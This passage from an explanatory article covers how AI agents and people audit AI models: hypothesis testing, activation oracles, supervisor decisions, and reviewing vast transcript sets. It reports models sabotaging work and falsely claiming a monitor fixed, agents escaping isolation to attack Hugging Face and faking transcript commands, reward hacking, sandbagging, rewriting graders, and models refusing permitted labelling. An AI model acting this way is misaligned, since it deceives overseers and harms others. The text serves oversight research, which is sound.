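Anyone who can edit the prompt can see the result directly and doesn't need a tool to predict it. The tools would be most useful where no clean edit exists, for example in deciding whether a model behaved well because of an unstated suspicion that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for such cases, since a tool that fails on cases people can check is hard to trust on others. The result is not conclusive, because they tested only tools that read activations and did not let the predictor change anything inside the target.

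### Why new questions need stricter tests

An agent that proposes many new hypotheses creates a statistical problem even if each test is sound. Suppose it proposes 1,000 hypotheses about a target, and 2% of them are true. The test detects a true hypothesis 80% of the time (its power) and wrongly passes a false one 5% of the time.

| Stage | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 20 | 980 | 2% |
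| After one test | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| After a second, independent test | about 13 | about 2.5 | 84% |

After one test, three out of four surviving findings are wrong. If π is the share of hypotheses that are true, the share of true findings after k independent tests is

π × 0.8ᵏ / (π × 0.8ᵏ + (1 − π) × 0.05ᵏ).

Many of the hypotheses that pass the test are false because so few of the 1,000 were true to begin with. If half had been true, a single test would have passed 400 true ones and 25 false ones, and a supervisor could reasonably have stopped there. Hypotheses that people already have reason to believe are more like this case. The further an agent's hypotheses depart from what anyone expected, the less its supervisor can rely on a single positive result.

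The second test takes little work because it covers only the 65 findings that survived the first. It loses about three more true findings, leaving about 13 of the original 20. It also has to be independent of the first test. If half of the 49 false findings passed because of a flaw in the prompts, and the second test uses the same prompts, those findings will pass again, leaving about 26 false findings alongside the 13 true ones. New prompts and a different method of measurement are therefore more useful than asking the agent to repeat its experiment.

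The supervisor also needs to know how many experiments the agent ran on each hypothesis. If it runs five independent experiments on each and reports any that succeed, a false hypothesis has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of passing. About 222 false findings would then pass the first test.

When a test samples responses, a larger sample reduces false alarms. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it. With ten responses before the edit and ten after, the measured rate would shift by at least 50 percentage points in about one test in 24. With 30 and 30, this would happen in about one test in 7,000. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 responses for their evaluation and ten for their training data.

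A larger sample does not fix a badly designed edit, however. An investigator who rewrites a long prompt may change two things at once and attribute the effect to the wrong one. Karvonen and colleagues had an agent redo each edit from a description of it, and about one claim in eight did not reproduce.

### Activation oracles as evidence

Could a supervisor skip the experiments and ask what the target's activations contain? An activation oracle seems to offer this. It is usually a copy of the target's underlying model, with extra training to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder words, and a program adds the target's activations to the oracle's own at those positions:

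r′ = r + s‖r‖ × h / ‖h‖.

Here h is the target's activation vector, r is the oracle's vector at the placeholder, and s sets the signal's strength. The formula rescales h to the length of r, so the oracle gets the activation's direction at a size it can handle. The oracle then answers in ordinary language.

An oracle is easy to use, but its answer comes from another trained model and may be wrong. It can also answer correctly without reading anything hidden. Activations carry information about the surrounding text, so the oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it, as a black-box tool would. To rule this out, researchers often test oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it.

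*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) uses this task to test whether an oracle's confidence predicts its accuracy. The researchers tested four oracles with 20 secret words and compared five ways of measuring confidence, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. Three of the methods are easy to compare. In the first, the oracle states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. In the second, it answers the same question 20 times, and the share of matching answers is the confidence. In the third, a forced choice, the researchers supply the 20 possible words and measure the probability the oracle assigns to each.

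The last three columns of the table give the chance that a correct answer receives higher confidence than an incorrect one.

| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | Stated number | Repeated answers | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
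| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

A model's stated confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. Forced choice from a list works much better, partly because most wrong free answers were generic words like "secret" or "password", which the list excludes. But the list must contain the right answer, and an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no such list. If the right answer is missing, forced choice will still return one of the others.

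The remaining option is to check whether repeated answers agree. Torrielli and colleagues found that the level of agreement was an imprecise estimate of the probability that an answer was correct, differing from the actual accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the oracle. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the method, but an auditor without an answer key may not have even those. Agreement can still help a supervisor decide which answers to check first.

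*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) tests whether agreement between repeated samples can filter out an oracle's wrong answers. On a secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed. The filter therefore discarded roughly three fifths of the correct answers along with most of the wrong ones. Bauer and colleagues also made the answers less vague by retraining oracles on better questions and giving them activations from several layers, but they report that the improved oracles still hallucinate frequently.

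Agreement does not protect against an error that an oracle makes every time. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a word. This training made the oracles worse at reading their own models. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle named the hidden word exactly in 94% of trials, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, which were harder for every oracle to read.

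Bersia and Gaintseva could still detect the hidden word inside the oracle with a simple classifier, even when the oracle failed to name it. A plausible explanation is that the word was present in nearly all of the training activations, whatever the question, so the oracle learned to ignore it as background. An auditor who adapts an oracle to a suspicious model could therefore make the oracle unable to report what makes the model suspicious. Testing the oracle on a different secret first may not reveal the problem, because an oracle that cannot report "leaf" may still report "moon" correctly.

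## What the human supervisor decides, and when

The human supervisor decides what an audit covers, which experiments need approval, when to redirect the agent, which findings to pursue, which tests a finding must pass before they believe it, and what to conclude. The supervisor has usually made several of these decisions before choosing the tests, and those earlier decisions also affect the result.

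Software developers already make similar decisions when they supervise coding agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of whom worked at the same company. The developers set limits before handing over a task, planned the work with the agent, occasionally watched it run, and reviewed the result. Supervising an audit is harder in one respect, because a developer usually knows what the finished program should do.

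### The scope of the audit

The supervisor first decides which version of the target to examine, which behaviours matter, what tools the auditor may use and how much it may spend. They need to know what earlier audits covered and what the available tools cannot examine. They also need a written plan from the auditor, which can reveal a misunderstanding before the auditor spends any of the budget.

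*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who had agents interview them about missing details, or who compared plans from several agents and looked for weak assumptions where the plans disagreed. An audit could start the same way. If one auditor plans to test a model only in English and another plans to use five languages, the supervisor learns that they had been choosing which languages to test without realising it.

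The supervisor also decides how much to tell the auditor. Hints can make the auditor much more accurate, as FIND's starting inputs did, but an auditor told what its supervisor suspects may look for little else.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) measured how extra material changes an audit. They used Petri, which examines only behaviour, to test models on coding tasks for harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking (here, using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task). Some auditors received a real codebase as inspiration, and others received transcripts of the target's answers on a related benchmark. A panel of judge models scored each conversation from 1 to 10, with about 20 conversations for each combination of auditor, target and material.

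Giving the auditor the codebase lowered the reward-hacking scores from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 in the two auditor–target pairs whose scores had room to fall. Giving it the transcripts raised the scores in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Neither had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours. The targets had not changed, so two supervisors who gave the auditor different reading material could have reached very different views of the same model.

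Slater and colleagues supplied the benchmark's abstract along with the transcripts, and most of the effect seems to have come from the abstract, which raised the scores almost as much on its own. The auditors apparently learned more from a description of how to bring out the behaviour than from evidence about the particular model. Even the abstract did not help when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently.

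A higher score also does not show what the auditor stopped looking for. Slater and colleagues suggest that a codebase could restrict an auditor to one setting and limit its creative choices, though they did not test whether this explains the lower scores. A supervisor can reduce the risk by giving hints to only some auditors and comparing what the two groups find.

### What happened when 71 people got hints from AI

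*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* offers better evidence on breadth, from a study in which AI agents gave hints to people rather than people to agents. It divides an audit into three stages. In the first, an agent suggests prompts, and a person decides what to send and reads the target's replies. In the second, a "Detector" agent marks possible failures and another agent drafts a report, which the person can edit. In the third, an agent groups the reports, which is the only step without human review of each output, and practitioners decide which findings matter.

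The participants were 71 students on one university course, most of whom had never tried to make a model misbehave. Each tested a shopping assistant for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it, and about half had the help first.

| Measure | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded (average per person) | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried per person | 2.5 | 3.3 |
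| Product categories tried per person | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Types of failure covered per person | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attacks rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The improvement in attack success is less certain than it looks, because the participants judged success themselves. With AI help, they could see the Detector's opinion, which may have changed their judgement as well as their attacks. Almost half of the participants (35 of 71) had no successful attacks with or without AI help.

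Individuals explored more widely with AI help, but the group as a whole did not, because even without it the 71 people together tried every attack strategy and covered every type of failure. An organisation that can afford only one or two human auditors would therefore gain more breadth from AI help than one with a large and varied team.

The suggestions also influenced what people wrote for themselves. Prompts that participants wrote in the AI-assisted session succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% in the unassisted session. Some participants learned new tactics, and 24 said the suggestions led them to attacks they might not have imagined. But six said they felt constrained by the style of the examples. One participant found the suggestions helpful as a starting point but less useful once they had a clear idea of their own. This influence is another reason for supervisors to list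 their own questions before they see an agent's.

### Which experiments need approval

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and a supervisor asks a black-box auditor whether the agent treats customers consistently. The supervisor has approved conversations with the refund agent, in which the agent claims to apply the same policy to everyone. The auditor suspects that the refund agent pays more to customers who threaten legal action. It thinks of an unplanned test in which it would open two accounts in the live shop, place identical orders and request refunds, with a legal threat in only one request.

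This is a good experiment because it measures what the target does rather than what it claims. But it would move real money and put false orders in the shop's records. If the target keeps notes on past customers, the test would also change the target, so later experiments would measure a slightly different system.

The approval decision should catch this, but a list of permitted commands might not. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used safety methods from industries such as aviation to analyse a typical AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. One safeguard they assumed was human approval for any command outside an approved list. In the refund test, the message that triggers the payment looks like every other message in the audit. The damage happens through the target's access to the payment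 system. (Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents do not specify who writes and updates such lists.)

A rule based on effects would work better. The auditor should have to ask the supervisor before doing anything that could alter the target's weights, memory or instructions, or that could reach a system outside the test environment, including through the target's own tools.

To judge such a request, the supervisor needs to see the exact actions proposed, every system those actions could affect, whether the effects can be undone, and what each possible result would show. The supervisor should also see the safest experiment that would answer the same question. Here, the auditor could use a copy of the target connected to a simulated payment system, which the supervisor can approve immediately. A live test could still be worthwhile, with the shop's consent and a spending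 limit, because the copy might behave differently if it recognises the simulation.

Approving every experiment would let the audit spend the shop's money and contaminate its own later results. Refusing them all would leave the supervisor with only the target's claim that it treats everyone alike, and would rule out many of the experiments that people had not thought of.

Asking the supervisor to approve every action doesn't solve the problem either. If an audit involves 2,000 actions and each approval takes 30 seconds, the supervisor will spend nearly 17 hours approving them, and the refund test will get the same 30 seconds as everything else. If only 20 actions need approval, the supervisor can spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who face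 repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper recommends saving people's attention for decisions that need judgement and letting them review related actions together.

### When to redirect the agent

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, perhaps because they had given the agents small tasks. Those who stepped in found corrections unreliable. One said the agent did not get back on track even with the right context, so they had to stop it, update the prompt and start again.

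A restart may suit an auditor especially well, because the new run need not inherit the hypothesis the old one was stuck on. To know when to step in, the supervisor needs to see which explanations the auditor is still considering, what each predicts for the next experiment, and how much of the budget remains. The supervisor should intervene if several experiments in a row could not have distinguished between the leading explanations, as when GPT-4 kept testing vehicles that fitted both "road" and "ground" transport. A strange result is a poor reason to intervene, because the auditor may have found something new.

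Redirecting an auditor also affects the evidence. A supervisor who keeps restarting the auditor until it reports what they expected has run several investigations and kept only one. The record should include the abandoned runs and the reason each was stopped.

Monitoring cannot replace approval either, because a warning may come too late. In the refund example, the shop would already have paid. OpenAI's automated review of its internal coding agents arrives about 30 minutes after a session, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*. Carlucci and colleagues write that a command to stop an agent could come too late if the signal reaches the person late or the organisation's procedures delay the response.

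### Which findings to pursue

An auditing agent can return thousands of conversations, and a person has to decide which deserve a closer look. Treutlein and colleagues tested how well a person can do this in January 2026. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage from an audit. An auditing agent held about 2,100 conversations with these and two harmless models, using about 700 seed instructions. Sam Bowman of Anthropic then had two hours to work out which models had been trained to sabotage.

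He identified all five correctly. He put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97%, and gave the harmless models less than a 50% chance of being saboteurs.

The agent created the situations in which the models misbehaved, and its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage. But its overall report and average scores revealed only one of the three sabotaging models. All five models, including the harmless ones, behaved erratically more often than Anthropic's released models do, so the clear cases of sabotage were hard to pick out from the many milder problems. Bowman found these cases by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. In one, a model that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor deleted the patterns the monitor searched for, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

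An average score can hide a few serious cases. If ten conversations out of 400 score 9 instead of 3, the average rises by only 0.15 points. A supervisor therefore needs to see the worst cases and their full transcripts, along with results from comparable models.

The test does not show that an audit would catch a model that conceals sabotage. The agent could read these models' private reasoning, where it found explicit statements of their goal. A model that had learned to hide its aims might not write them down. If it made only small errors that looked like honest mistakes, no single conversation would reveal the sabotage, and someone would have to compare its average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their agents do this effectively. A model might also recognise the audit and behave well until deployment.

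Clearing two harmless models is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. An auditor that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

How serious a finding is also depends on who receives it. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* reports interviews with four practitioners who evaluate AI systems in online retail. One started with the most common type of failure and another with the most severe. A third would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. So the practitioners needed to know how often each attack had been tried as well as how often it had worked. They also wanted to repeat successful attacks after a fix, which requires a record of the whole conversation, not just a description of the failure.

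The practitioners also had questions about the auditing agents, such as whether the agents' attack strategies were up to date. One described how the work had changed: "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents."

### What to conclude

An auditor normally delivers a finding with its own explanation, which can make it hard for the supervisor to form an independent view. In the study with 71 participants, the Detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 AI-assisted attacks. In 96% of those cases, the participant recorded the same type of failure as the Detector. Participants also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One said that when working with AI they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

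The 96% figure needs some care, though, because the same participants counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful. They must therefore have recorded the Detector's category for more than 200 attacks they did not consider successful. They seem to have accepted its categories more readily than its verdicts on whether attacks succeeded. We also can't tell how often they were wrong to agree, because no independent expert rated the conversations.

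Carlucci and colleagues expect a similar problem when people review an agent's code. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first may only check that the code does what the agent intended, without asking whether that intention was right. They argue that this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. They predict this from their analysis and have not measured it, but interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues give it some support. Several developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.

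It would help if the supervisor read the auditor's explanation last. They could first look at the target's responses and the experiments that produced them, including the ones that failed, and write down what they think is happening. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of "pre-commitment", which also leaves a record of where the supervisor and the auditor disagreed.

Besides accepting or rejecting the report, the supervisor can ask for another experiment or accept a narrower claim. In the refund example, a simulated test could justify the conclusion that a copy of the target paid more after legal threats, but it could not establish how much the shop had overpaid.

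### Whether supervisors learn from the work or lose their skills

A supervisor who looks at the evidence first must understand the target well enough to interpret that evidence. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that people build this understanding by talking with the model itself. In their "agentic interpretability", the model being studied acts as a teacher, which distinguishes the approach from the work of an interpretability agent. The model keeps track of what the person knows, volunteers explanations and adapts them during the conversation, while the person learns to predict the model. One of their imagined examples is a version of AlphaZero that could discuss chess, set puzzles just beyond a player's ability and answer questions about them.

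If this worked, it would help most with findings that rely on concepts people lack.

Kim and colleagues admit that the method would be hard to evaluate. The person's replies shape the explanation, so different people will have different conversations, and researchers cannot easily repeat one or isolate what made it work. They call this the "human-entangled-in-the-loop" problem. One solution they offer is to test what the person has learned. The person predicts some property of new inputs and outputs, such as whether the model would judge an output to be a good answer to its input, and researchers count how many predictions are right. Language models could stand in for people during development, but only as a rough guide.

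The method also relies on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues say that talking to a deceptive model could miss important behaviours, and that inspecting its internals directly may suit safety-critical work better. Even an honest model may not know why it behaves as it does. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers question a model while altering its internals and compare its explanations with the effects, but they had not tried this.

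Mitchell and colleagues are much more pessimistic about how working with agents affects people. They argue that using AI agents for a long time weakens the attention, judgement and specialist skills that oversight requires. Their argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are for the rare cases when they must step in. Training could make the problem worse, because agents may learn to produce whatever tired people accept if developers treat hasty approvals as a sign of good work.

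The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues has no experiment of its own, and some of its evidence comes from quite different activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that checking a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long series of actions.

Both papers could be right, since they describe different ways of working. Supervisors get regular practice if they predict results and question explanations, but not if they mostly click "approve". An organisation could find out which is happening by asking its supervisors, every few months, to predict a target's responses to new prompts without AI help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether its supervisor catches them. If supervisors start to miss more of these errors,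 the organisation can give them breaks, move them to other tasks or have them do some audits unaided.

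## How people review audits too large to read

A supervisor can look at the evidence before the auditor's explanation only if the evidence is short enough to read. Bowman had about 2,100 conversations and could use their scores to find the worst ones. A few months later, three people had to work out what more than a thousand AI agents had done, using records that would take one person decades to read.

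### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to exchange messages while OpenAI was testing them on a hacking benchmark, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their methods in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

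OpenAI gave them two main sets of records:

- about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long
- about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, most of them fragments of files, which the investigators pieced together into some 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.

In the Semafor column *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) compares the length of the transcripts to that of 10,000 typical novels. A person reading one novel a day would need about 27 years to read that much.

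The investigators therefore handed most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These "analysis agents", which often managed large nested trees of sub-agents, searched for patterns and picked out a small number of snippets for the three people to inspect. The agents could read records but could not question the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI did not make it available. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

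By the end, computing speed was hardly the constraint, but people still had to decide which of the pages the agents produced to believe. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. At the highest rate, agents could in principle read 1,300 transcripts of three million tokens each in about ten minutes.

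### What went wrong in the analysis

Wijk and colleagues tried to spot-check as much as they could, but a message or a line of reasoning often made little sense without a lot of context. One request on the message board, for example, was a single string of capitals and underscores that combined two agents' names, a software vulnerability and a code version. The analysis agents' reports were also long and hard to follow, and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators had to take much of the analysis on trust.

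Some misunderstandings lasted a long time. Until their third visit, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a term in the messages, meant a phase of one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether the analysis agents caused this mistake, but it could survive spot checks because a message about "PHASEONE" can make sense on either reading.

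The analysis agents also tended to believe the agents they were reading about. Albergotti recounts an example in which one analysis agent did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board". That board was the message board where the attacking agents were making their plans. The second AI reviewer made the result worse because it had the same weakness as the first.

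The investigators used a classifier to sort messages by purpose, but it was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs. So they merged the two categories in their chart, which made the finding less detailed but easier to defend.

Wijk and colleagues give three reasons for caution about their own findings:

- The analysis agents may have made errors that nobody has caught. Several errors and poor judgements went unnoticed for some time, so the investigators expect that others remain.
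- The analysis agents' biases probably affected what the investigators came to believe. The chosen anecdotes may make the attackers look better-intentioned than they were, or more impressive and better coordinated.
- The investigators had no reliable protection against an analysis agent that lied. They noticed no lies, but about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

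They thought that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the errors and written much more useful reports. They also considered a similar investigation without AI completely infeasible in the time they had. These judgements are compatible because three people working without AI for six days would have read a tiny part of the material carefully and known nothing about the rest.

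Greenblatt "semi-jokingly" called the effort a "slop-vestigation", and Albergotti concluded that using AI to counter AI came up short. That conclusion seems too sweeping, because some findings rest on much better checks than others.

### Checks that worked

To estimate how much of the agents' activity their transcripts covered, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it, because many had gaps or ended early.

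This is a good check because the messages were chosen at random, so the analysis agents could not steer the investigators towards convenient ones. It also only requires finding out whether a transcript contains the action that wrote each message, so nobody has to interpret an agent's motives. A person can quickly confirm a match even if an AI agent found it. The result is fairly precise too. If the true share is 90%, a random sample of 100 will usually give a figure within about six percentage points of it.

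Smaller random samples can still be useful. In 30 randomly chosen transcripts, nine agents had received work that originated with the "PHASEONE" coordinator, directly or through other agents. The true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. That range is too wide for a precise claim, but the sample shows that the coordinator's work was reaching other agents.

Random sampling helps only if the records are reasonably complete, and at first the investigators' records were not. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Nobody could use these to estimate how many agents joined the attack, because the search favoured agents that had joined it. After the investigators noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for contact with the message board. Wijk and colleagues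 substantially revised their report after each return visit.

They also looked beyond the data they had, at another 18.8 million entries in the storage area that held the board. They examined these with an OpenAI researcher and judged that the entries were not deliberate communication.

Even a complete set of transcripts could have been misleading, because some agents had learned to run one command while the transcript showed another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked commands or outputs. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". A careful fake would be harder to notice, so the investigators could not rule out others. A supervisor who checks an auditor's summary against a faked transcript would not catch the fake, because the two would match. Comparing the transcript with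 a separate record, as the investigators did with the message board, gives a better chance of catching it.

### What a clean spot check establishes

Suppose a supervisor picks 100 statements at random from an auditor's analysis, checks them and finds no errors. If a share p of all the statements are wrong, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

If a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen statements and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, at 95% confidence. At an error rate of p, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 0.0295. In an analysis of 10,000 statements, a 3% error rate would be about 300 errors.

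If a supervisor checks n statements and finds no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. To show that fewer than one statement in 1,000 is wrong, the supervisor would need about 3,000 checks without finding an error.

The calculation assumes that the supervisor recognises every error they see. If they notice only half, the condition becomes (1 − p/2)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, and the true error rate could be almost 6%. Supervisors could realistically miss errors this often when a snippet makes sense only in context. The supervisor also has to choose the statements at random. If the auditor chooses them, 100 correct ones are weak evidence about the rest. Checking the auditor's statements also cannot reveal findings it left out.

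### Testing AI reviewers on labelled transcripts

Measuring how much an AI reviewer misses requires transcripts in which people have already established what happened. METR (2025) released a dataset for this purpose, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks.

People reviewed 2,690 of the 10,919 transcripts. They found behaviour of interest in 1,676, such as cheating or giving up early, and confirmed that the other 1,014 were harmless. METR presumes that the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts are harmless too, but estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. It therefore tested AI reviewers only on the transcripts that people had checked. Otherwise, a reviewer that correctly spotted misbehaviour in a mislabelled transcript would have been scored as raising a false alarm.

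METR focused on reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In one case of reward hacking, a model had to make a training script run faster, but instead it presented the reference model as the finished result without training anything.

METR searched its existing transcripts for sandbagging and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform. The model kept mentioning these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit the mentions out. METR's reviewers checked 100 edited transcripts and found no faulty edits. If they chose the 100 at random, up to 3% of the edits could still be faulty, or about 130 of the 4,426 transcripts that include reasoning.

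At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best AI reviewers caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour. Reviewers needed to read the model's reasoning to detect sandbagging, but reading it made little difference for reward hacking. METR suspects this is because cheating usually leaves signs in the code, whereas a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. Making the reasoning shorter, vaguer or multilingual had little effect on the results.

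These figures probably overstate how well the reviewers do. Only 103 of the reward-hacking examples arose without prompting, and the sandbagging that METR had asked for was often obvious. METR considers a strong result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated the test with three newer reviewers (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and two of the original ones (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano). At the same false-positive rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. All of them recognised a case in which OpenAI's o3 had rewritten part of the grading software to accept every answer.

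The sandbagging result is at the bottom of METR's range from a year earlier, so better models may not have helped much there. METR had already warned that some sandbagging probably can't be detected from a transcript.

Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have changed this, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An organisation that upgrades its AI reviewer could have the same problem. If its software records refusals as "nothing found", unread transcripts will look clean, so the supervisor should see a separate count of refusals.

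### Why most alarms can be false

When misbehaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones, just as false findings did when few of an agent's hypotheses were true. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 transcripts and 1% of them are bad. Its AI reviewer detects 98% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The numbers of true and false alarms are then

0.98 × 1,000 = 980 and 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950.

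Only about one alarm in six is real. Checking all 5,930 alarms at ten minutes each would take almost 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's full-time work. Ten minutes would be far too short for transcripts as long as those from the Hugging Face incident.

On the MALT transcripts that people reviewed, about 97% of the same reviewer's alarms would be correct, because 62% of those transcripts contain behaviour of interest. METR cautions that MALT's labels do not show how common the behaviour is in general, because the organisation looked for unusual cases. A supervisor who tests a reviewer on a dataset like this should therefore expect a much larger share of the reviewer's alarms to be false in actual use.

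Lowering the false-positive rate helps a great deal:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 1% | 980 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 980 | 99 | 91% |

The table is optimistic because it keeps detection at 98% throughout. In practice, a reviewer with a stricter threshold for raising an alarm also misses more bad transcripts. METR concluded that AI reviewers can be useful if people have time to check some false alarms, but need to improve considerably where people can accept only a few.

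### Estimating how common a behaviour is

Hall and Thompson found AI reviewers extremely useful for estimating how often misbehaviour occurs, but did not consider them a feasible way to catch nearly every case. The two tasks differ because an estimate can be right even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

Let π be the share of transcripts that are bad, s the share of bad ones that the reviewer detects, and f its false-positive rate. The share of all transcripts that it flags is

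r = sπ + f(1 − π), so π = (r − f) / (s − f).

In the example, the reviewer flags 5.93% of the transcripts, so π = (0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.01. This is correct, and nobody had to check which alarms were real.

But for rare behaviours the formula is very sensitive to f. If the organisation assumes that f is 5%, based on an earlier test, when it is 6% on the organisation's own transcripts, it would estimate that 2.1% of those transcripts are bad, about twice the true figure.

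It is safer for people to read some of the transcripts themselves. They might choose 300 at random from those the reviewer flagged and 300 at random from those it did not. About 50 of the flagged ones would be bad, which implies roughly 740 to 1,240 bad transcripts among all those flagged. They would most likely find no bad ones in the unflagged sample, but up to 1% of the 94,070 unflagged transcripts, or about 940, could still be bad.

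After reading 600 transcripts, people could estimate that between 0.7% and 2.2% of all the transcripts are bad. That may be enough to decide whether a problem is rare or whether a new model is much worse than the last one, but it is not much use to someone who needs to find every case. They would have found about 50 bad transcripts, hundreds more would remain among the flagged transcripts they had not read, and they could not rule out that the reviewer had missed hundreds of others. To show that it had missed fewer than 100, they would have to read about 2,800 unflagged transcripts without finding a bad one.

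The Hugging Face investigation needed both kinds of answer. How many agents joined the attack is a question of prevalence, and misreading a few transcripts would barely change the count. But the attack began with a single agent, which found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, posted them to the board, and the next day discovered the first way to exploit the company's servers. Reviewers who missed that agent could have counted the participants correctly and still failed to explain the attack.

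When an audit is too large to read, a supervisor can start from a known event and work backwards instead of searching every transcript for anything suspicious. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on this approach, tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. It works well for reconstructing a known incident, but it gives the supervisor no starting point for misbehaviour that nobody has noticed.

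### What outside readers can check

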